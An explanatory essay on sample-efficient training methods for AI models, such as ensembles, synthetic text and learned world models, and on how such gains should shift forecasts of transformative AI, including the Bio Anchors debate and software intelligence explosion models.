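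Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. One track allows an hour on eight GPUs and another has almost no limit on computation, so comparing them can show how much of the progress came from using more computation.

Both tracks started at a loss of 3.402 in late February 2026. By 26 April, contestants on the one-hour track had reached 3.195, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. Their changes included shuffling the text before every pass and averaging a model's parameters over the last part of training. On the unlimited track, the record reached 3.001 on 23 April, after 68 hours on 32 GPUs, about 350 times the GPU time of the first entry. So about half of the total fall in loss needed little extra computation.

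In March, Q Labs announced a data multiplier of 10, using an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. In June, Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, raised it to about 12 with a method called q0, and to 12.9 with a larger version.

q0 builds its ensemble by saving many copies of a model during one long run, instead of training each member from scratch. Every two epochs, it makes the training adjustments larger to push the network away from its current solution, then makes them smaller so the network settles into a new one, and saves a copy. After a warm-up, each new copy learns both from the text and from the probabilities that the previous copy assigned to every possible next token. At the end, q0 uses held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets in the average. It often keeps copies that are mediocre alone but get right what the others get wrong.

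With this method, Mandal and colleagues matched the earlier 256-pass ensemble after about 56 passes. Counting only passes, the computation needed for a tenfold data multiplier fell from 26 times that of standard training to about 6 times. The real saving is smaller, because each training step also has to run the previous copy. Returns diminish quickly after that. Going from 256 passes to 960 took nearly four times the computation but raised the data multiplier only from 12 to 12.9, which reduces the data needed by 7%. The best 256-pass version also has to run 128 copies for every prediction, although 16 do almost as well.

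### Synthetic text

A developer can also have a model rewrite the corpus, so that each pass presents the same facts in different words. Qin and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce up to 16 versions of each document, in forms such as tables and lists of questions. For small models with little text, training on the rewrites worked better than repeating the original documents. By their formula, rewriting gives almost no benefit to models of 7 billion parameters or more that already have plenty of text.

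The computation used to write the new versions was not counted. At two operations per parameter, the rewriting model uses about 3.4 billion operations to produce each token. Training a 30-million-parameter model on that token takes only 180 million, so rewriting takes about 19 times as much computation as training. The two amounts are about equal for a model with 600 million parameters. Rewriting helps small models most, and they are where it adds the most computation relative to training. The rewriting model had also been trained on text outside the corpus, so its versions may contain information that the original documents lacked.

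Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly avoids that second problem. It finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses this model to write new documents for the final training run. Ordinary training treats documents as unrelated, so it doesn't directly use the fact that two of them may present the same idea. In tests on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, adding the new documents helped more than repeating the original text. It produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have produced. The comparison held the number of tokens in the final run equal, so it doesn't count the computation used to find the pairs, train the model that writes the new documents, and generate them.

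The artificial patterns that Lee and colleagues used contain no language. They came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change step by step according to one rule. Each sequence follows a different random rule, so a model can predict it only by working out the rule from what came before. This is meant to teach the model a general habit of finding structure. Lee and colleagues reported that 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared a model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, which would be a gain in both data and compute efficiency.

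Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text. They got nearly the same benefit, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Then they changed the random initial values of the model's token representations. That alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the cellular automata no longer helped.

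They also gave both approaches the same total computation. With only 100 million tokens of text, spending any share of the budget on cellular automata gave a worse loss than rereading the text. With 50 billion training tokens, the automata brought no improvement. They did help when added on top of the full text budget with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but that advantage disappeared by a billion tokens.

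The earlier comparison with web text may have been unfair too. It used web text only as a warm-up and restarted the training schedule before the main run. Stern and colleagues found that restarting this way hurts a model that reads ordinary text throughout. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit of such warm-ups varied between runs, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens. Cellular automata are the best-known method that seemed to save both data and computation, but on this evidence they save neither at any ordinary scale.

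### Practice inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program can replay its stored experience, as EfficientZero does, or practise inside a model of the world that it has learned. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then trained by trial and error entirely inside that simulation. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes thousands of steps in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that learned by imitation used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse.

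Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings that included the player's key presses. When only 100 hours of its training video included them, its model kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do. That matters for robots, because there is plenty of plain video but few recordings of a robot's exact movements.

Steven Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. He puts AlphaZero's training at 40 million games against itself, about twice the figure that Ye and colleagues give. If someone proved that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with the real rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting. But he would still consider the 40 million games a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns, since no one would call a person who played that many games of chess in their head a quick learner.

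The usual reply is that real data is often scarce. Byrnes accepts this and calls such methods helpful and important for anyone with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data. He objects only to comparisons with people, because he doesn't find it plausible that people unconsciously run huge numbers of fast simulations.

Replacing real attempts with simulated ones also saves almost nothing in chess, because a real game of self-play is itself a computation. The same goes for much of the reinforcement learning that language models now get. When the task is to write a program, running the program often takes less computing than having a large network predict the result. But with a robot that takes a minute per attempt and sometimes breaks, a hundredfold reduction in real attempts can justify a great deal of computing.

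For text, the extra computation these methods need is shrinking as a share of training budgets. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. At that rate, in about two and a half years a method that multiplies training computation by 26 would take up the same share of the budget as an ordinary run does today. Price and colleagues think that if developers can't get around a shortage of data, small specialised systems could come to dominate the market.

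### Telling a better learner from a larger budget

A practical test is to compare the new method with the old one using the same data and the same total computation. If the new method still does better, it is a better learning method. If its advantage disappears, the gain came from using more computation, though the method may still be the right choice when data is scarce.

Plain repetition fails the test, since fresh text is always at least as good for the same computation. The advantage of large ensembles comes mostly from extra passes. The cellular automata clearly fail. The improvements on the Slowrun's one-hour track pass or very nearly pass, and q0 probably passes when compared with an ordinary ensemble. EfficientZero's gain over MuZero also looks like better learning, because both programs planned in the same way and played for the same two hours. Dreamer 4 is harder to judge, because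 its hundredfold saving in data does not measure how much computation went into building its simulation and practising there.

A method can pass the test without being a large win. Kim and colleagues point out that many machine learning benchmarks offered little data before large language models, and that regularisation and ensembles produced the best results on one of them. Developers of large models later copied their weight decay setting from one recipe to the next, and it was too weak for a small corpus. Much of the recent progress has come from adapting these old techniques to much larger models.

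## How to weigh a sample-efficiency gain in a timeline forecast

Forecasters usually count better algorithms as extra effective compute. A gain in sample efficiency therefore brings advanced AI closer only if it also reduces the compute needed, or if it eases a data shortage that would otherwise have slowed progress.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. What a developer can afford depends on

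$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Nobody knew how much computation the system would need, so Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as guides. For most of these "anchors", she calculated

$$\text{computation needed} = \text{operations per second of experience} \times \text{seconds per data point} \times \text{data points}$$

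The middle factor is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Sample efficiency affects the last factor. A learner that needs a tenth as many data points, with the same computation for each, needs a tenth of the total computation.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years for better algorithms to halve this | Most that algorithms could ever save |
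|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 100x |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 3 | 100x |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 3 | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2 | 10,000x |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 100,000x |

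The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The last column quantifies the idea that few large wins remain. Under the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, all improvements after 2020 can combine to at most about a 1,000-fold gain. Three tenfold wins would reach that limit, with no room for small gains.

Cotra based the halving times mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can't aim directly at a transformative system that nobody has built, as they can at a simple benchmark. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

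Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

Algorithmic progress was the weakest part of the Bio Anchors forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

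At 3.0 times a year, six years of progress compound to about 730-fold, which is most of the 1,000-fold allowance and far more than the 100-fold one. Either there was much more room for improvement than Cotra assumed, or the measured gains include things she wasn't counting, such as better training data and the Transformer's advantage, which grows with scale.

### A faster route or a different one

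Yudkowsky criticized the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know so little about how much AGI needs that their forecasts fail.

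He called Cotra's halving time a tunable parameter that let her arrive at the traditional answer of about thirty years. He also thought it described the wrong kind of progress. He wrote that the people who build AGI in 2040 will be using computing power in a different way, not running her imagined training process with better algorithms.

To show the problem, he applied the halving time to the past. It seemed to imply that pre-Transformer methods could match GPT-2 using about twice as much computation. It also implied only a 50-fold gain since 2006, so methods from before deep learning should be able to do anything AI could do in 2021 if given fifty times the computation.

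Later evidence supports him on GPT-2. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted put a modern Transformer about 1,300 times ahead of an LSTM for a run of 10²¹ operations, roughly the size of GPT-2's. Improvements made after GPT-2 account for some of that, but the rest is probably still in the hundreds. These figures are extrapolated from small runs, but the gap was at least sixfold even in those, so a factor of two looks much too low.

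Holden Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's report didn't assume anyone would build AGI by the method it modeled. Once developers can afford one route, they will take that route or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on how long AGI will take. He also wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that even the highest requirements she estimated would probably become affordable this century.

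Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. An upper limit is valid only if the compute-heavy route works at all, and he suspected that scaled-up GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone far past that, although part of the progress came from reasoning training. Karnofsky's defence has held up better than Yudkowsky's objection on this point, but it fits the framework better than the published date of 2050, because Cotra had described her probabilities as a "rough central estimate", neither conservative nor aggressive, and people used the date that way.

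Karnofsky also thought it was wrong to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, since deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade. Alexander judges that no such shift had happened by 2026. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for reasoning that AGI would come before 2050 because deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would replace it with something better.

One can also forecast a paradigm shift without turning it into a multiplier. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last shift, the rule gives

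$$P(\text{new shift within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{t+x}$$

Transformers are nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule uses almost no information about AI. It leaves out the rapid growth in the number of researchers, which should bring the next shift sooner, and it gives no estimate of how much the new paradigm would save. But it shows that someone who thinks language models are a dead end can't safely conclude that AGI is decades away.

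### How a limit on progress changes the value of a win

Another weakness of Cotra's model was that she used single numbers for algorithmic progress where she could have used ranges. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model uses ranges for both the pace and the limit. It starts from progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplies the growth rate by a factor for how well such progress carries over to transformative AI. The middle value of that factor is about two thirds. If v is the gain that the trend would give with no limit and L is the largest possible gain, the model uses

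$$\text{actual gain} = L\left(1 - e^{-v/L}\right)$$

When v is small compared with L, the actual gain is almost equal to v. If L is 1,000, an early tenfold win that takes v from 10 to 100 raises the actual gain from about 10 to 95, a factor of 9.6. A later tenfold win that takes v from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the actual gain from 632 to about 1,000, a factor of only 1.6.

Epoch AI took its values for L from a poll of its own staff. The middle of the range is about 160,000-fold, and the 80% interval runs from roughly 180-fold to a trillion-fold. An interval that wide suggests that nobody knows how much room is left.

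With these inputs, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, but a 10% chance that it would come after 2084. Its developers presented this as an extrapolation of trends, not as their overall view. The model also holds L fixed within each simulated future, though a tenfold win in a field that seemed near its limit would be a good reason to raise L.

### How much time a gain saves

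Suppose that developers need a million times more effective compute than they have, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They will close the gap in six years. A new method with a compute multiplier of four reduces the gap to 250,000-fold, which takes 5.4 years, so the method saves 0.6 years. In general, if a gain has a compute multiplier m and effective compute grows g times a year,

$$\text{years saved} = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

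| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close a million-fold gap | Saved by a 4x gain | Saved by a 10x gain | Saved by a 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x (Cotra's assumption) | 10.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10x | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 36x (3.6x from hardware and 10x from software) | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The tenfold figure for software in the last row is Anson Ho's best guess. The faster the field is moving, the less time any one gain saves. Changing the growth rate from 3.6x to 10x moves the forecast date by almost five years. A hundredfold gain would move it by less than that in every row.

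The table also assumes that the gain comes on top of everything the forecaster already expected. Past growth in effective compute includes past discoveries, so anyone who extends the trend is already counting on new ones. If the fourfold gain is one of them, it saves no time. A gain can also be partly expected. Suppose the forecaster expected software to improve threefold this year, and the new method turns out to be the whole year's progress. Only the extra factor of 4/3 is unexpected, and it saves about six weeks.

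It isn't clear how much improvement in sample efficiency the current trend already includes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, because most of the progress seems to come from more and better data. If he is right, a real gain in sample efficiency would be less likely to be part of the trend already. Ho and his co-authors split past software gains in language models into data savings and parameter savings, and found that data savings made up most of the gain. But Ho writes for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting method sometimes reversed that result.

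A gain that changes the later pace can be worth much more than a one-off saving. If a new method made progress a fifth faster on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year instead of tenfold. Developers would close the million-fold gap in five years instead of six, even if the method gave no immediate saving.

### What a gain has to do before it moves the date

EfficientZero shows how an impressive result can fail to move a forecast.

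| Question | EfficientZero |
|---|---|
| Is data holding back progress toward advanced AI? | On Atari 100k it was, by design. Language-model developers still had plenty of text in 2021. |
| Does the gain hold in larger runs? | Only partly. Two of the three additions mattered much less when the program had plenty of play. |
| Does it transfer to other tasks? | It carried over to simulated robot control, but nobody has shown a similar gain for language models. |
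| Is it additional to the trend? | A fourfold gain over two years was about normal. |
| Does it raise the later rate of progress? | Record scores rose more slowly over the next three years. |

Given these answers, EfficientZero should have changed a 2021 forecast very little. It could have mattered more to people who, like Vanessa Kosoy, saw deep learning's need for so much data as a sign that it was not enough for AGI. In Cotra's framework, a result that weakens this argument changes the estimate of how much computation AGI needs. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the lifetime anchor lowers the average requirement, calculated on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of 4.4, slightly more than a fourfold gain in efficiency would. Results from two hours of Atari play may not justify moving that much weight, since most of those games need neither language nor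 long-term planning.

Relieving a shortage of data may not bring the forecast date forward either. If training compute quadruples every year, developers who split it optimally between model size and data want about twice as many tokens each year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would therefore put off a shortage by about three and a half years. That brings the date forward only for forecasters who had expected a shortage to slow progress. Those who extended the old trend had already assumed there would be no shortage, so for them the gain just keeps the date from slipping.

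The method also has to beat ordinary training that uses the same computing budget and all the available text. If it needs so much computation that it only matches ordinary training, it saves no time.

Small experiments are a poor guide to what will work in large runs. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas look useless at small scale but work at large scale. For example, Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

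A learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a network it trained does not. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could change the world, points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life as hunters, and people now use it for string theory. Because these are all famous successes, they can't show how often a new learning method fails to transfer. Still, a gain from changing how a program learns is a better candidate for transfer than one from data chosen for a particular test.

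### Whether AI needs to learn as efficiently as people

Patel argues that AI companies can automate a great deal of office work without matching human sample efficiency. Developers can collect examples of the common tasks of accountants, analysts and programmers and train models on them. A model can learn from every public program on GitHub and then use what it learned in billions of sessions. A person who needed to read that much before writing useful code would never be worth training, because human lives are too short and each person can work on only one project at a time.

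As a made-up example, if teaching a model one office skill costs $100 million and people use the skill a billion times, the training costs ten cents per use. A method that needed a hundredth of the data might cut this to a tenth of a cent, which would raise profits but hardly change what the model can do.

The argument is weaker for tasks that nobody can prepare for. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, which people often expect AI to automate first, involve problems far from anything in the training data. If ten firms in the world use a certain process, there may never be a thousand examples of it to train on. Forethought expects a similar difficulty with AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that shows good research taste, such as judging which experiments are worth running. If skills learned by trial and error don't transfer well, developers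 may have to build training material for nearly every part of a researcher's job.

But models can also learn from material in their working memory, which already takes far fewer examples than training does. GPT-6 Astra's performance in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that this can be enough for small tasks. Jobs in which someone builds up knowledge over months are harder. Forethought suspects that models would need a richer form of memory for these, one that stores their internal representations as well as words.

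The value of greater sample efficiency depends on what kind of work leads to transformative AI. If automating common tasks is enough, today's methods may produce transformative AI before sample efficiency improves, and a 100-fold gain would save little time. If AI has to handle new problems with few examples, the same gain could matter more than any amount of extra compute.

### AI researchers that make AI learn faster

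AI systems may themselves find a more efficient learner. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI able to do all the work of AI researchers could improve its own software, and the improved AI could then do better or faster research. If progress keeps accelerating without more hardware, they call the result a software intelligence explosion. A long series of ordinary improvements would be enough, without any large wins, if each one helped produce the next quickly enough.

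The opposing force is that good ideas get harder to find. In the standard model, software efficiency, A, grows as a power of all the research done so far, R:

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

Doubling the total research multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. In the simplest version, a doubling of efficiency also doubles how much research the AI systems can do in a month. Each new doubling then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but the systems work twice as fast:

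$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes about 2.4 months with r at 1.5 and about 15 months with r at 0.75.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. They concluded that r is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to fully automate the research could lead to much more powerful systems within months. They acknowledged that a fixed supply of chips would limit the number of experiments and that training each new system might take months, but they thought researchers could plausibly find ways around both problems.

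Forethought's 2026 essay considers whether a shortage of data would prevent this. It argues that the process doesn't need a growing supply of data, because better software means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Once AI systems are extremely good at AI research, they could look for a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. They could develop it on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and keep whatever transfers.

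Learning the rest of the economy's jobs would then take fairly little data. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share these recordings, since what their staff know is often their main advantage. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate system for each firm and promise not to use that firm's data elsewhere. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

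The weak point is the period before the sample-efficient learner exists. Today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs, not just the original paper. When AI systems invent a replacement, that material won't exist yet. They may then fall behind human researchers on the new methods, even if they match them on the old ones. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI systems could catch up by writing large amounts of practice material about each invention, which takes time and computing power, or by becoming more sample-efficient.

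Human data also becomes less useful as AI improves. Filtering text and paying experts for demonstrations can't produce examples of work better than any human's, so AI systems would have to create those examples from scratch.

Forethought thinks these problems would make the explosion take longer, though probably no more than twice as long, and would not stop it from accelerating. In the formula above, if every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same. But this assumes that the tax stays about the same. If each new paradigm were further from anything people had written about, and so harder for AI systems to learn, the tax would grow, and progress could slow down instead.

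A shortage of computing power is a more serious obstacle, as Ho and Forethought both recognise. Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer get much of their measured gain from more chips, and the number of chips hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's example, holding training computation constant would halve the pace of progress and therefore halve r. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion, but is confident that a shortage of data would not.

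Several earlier estimates of r assumed that software improves threefold a year. Ho's own guess of tenfold would raise r several times over, but dependence on scale would lower it again. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he studied the question, though he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year. He also notes that the bottleneck may matter less for gains from better data, since AI systems might be able to build better training tasks without larger training runs.

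A fixed supply of chips also limits which kinds of data efficiency would help. Ensembles, repeated passes and synthetic text would use up scarce compute, so AI systems in that position would need a method that learns more from each example with little extra compute.
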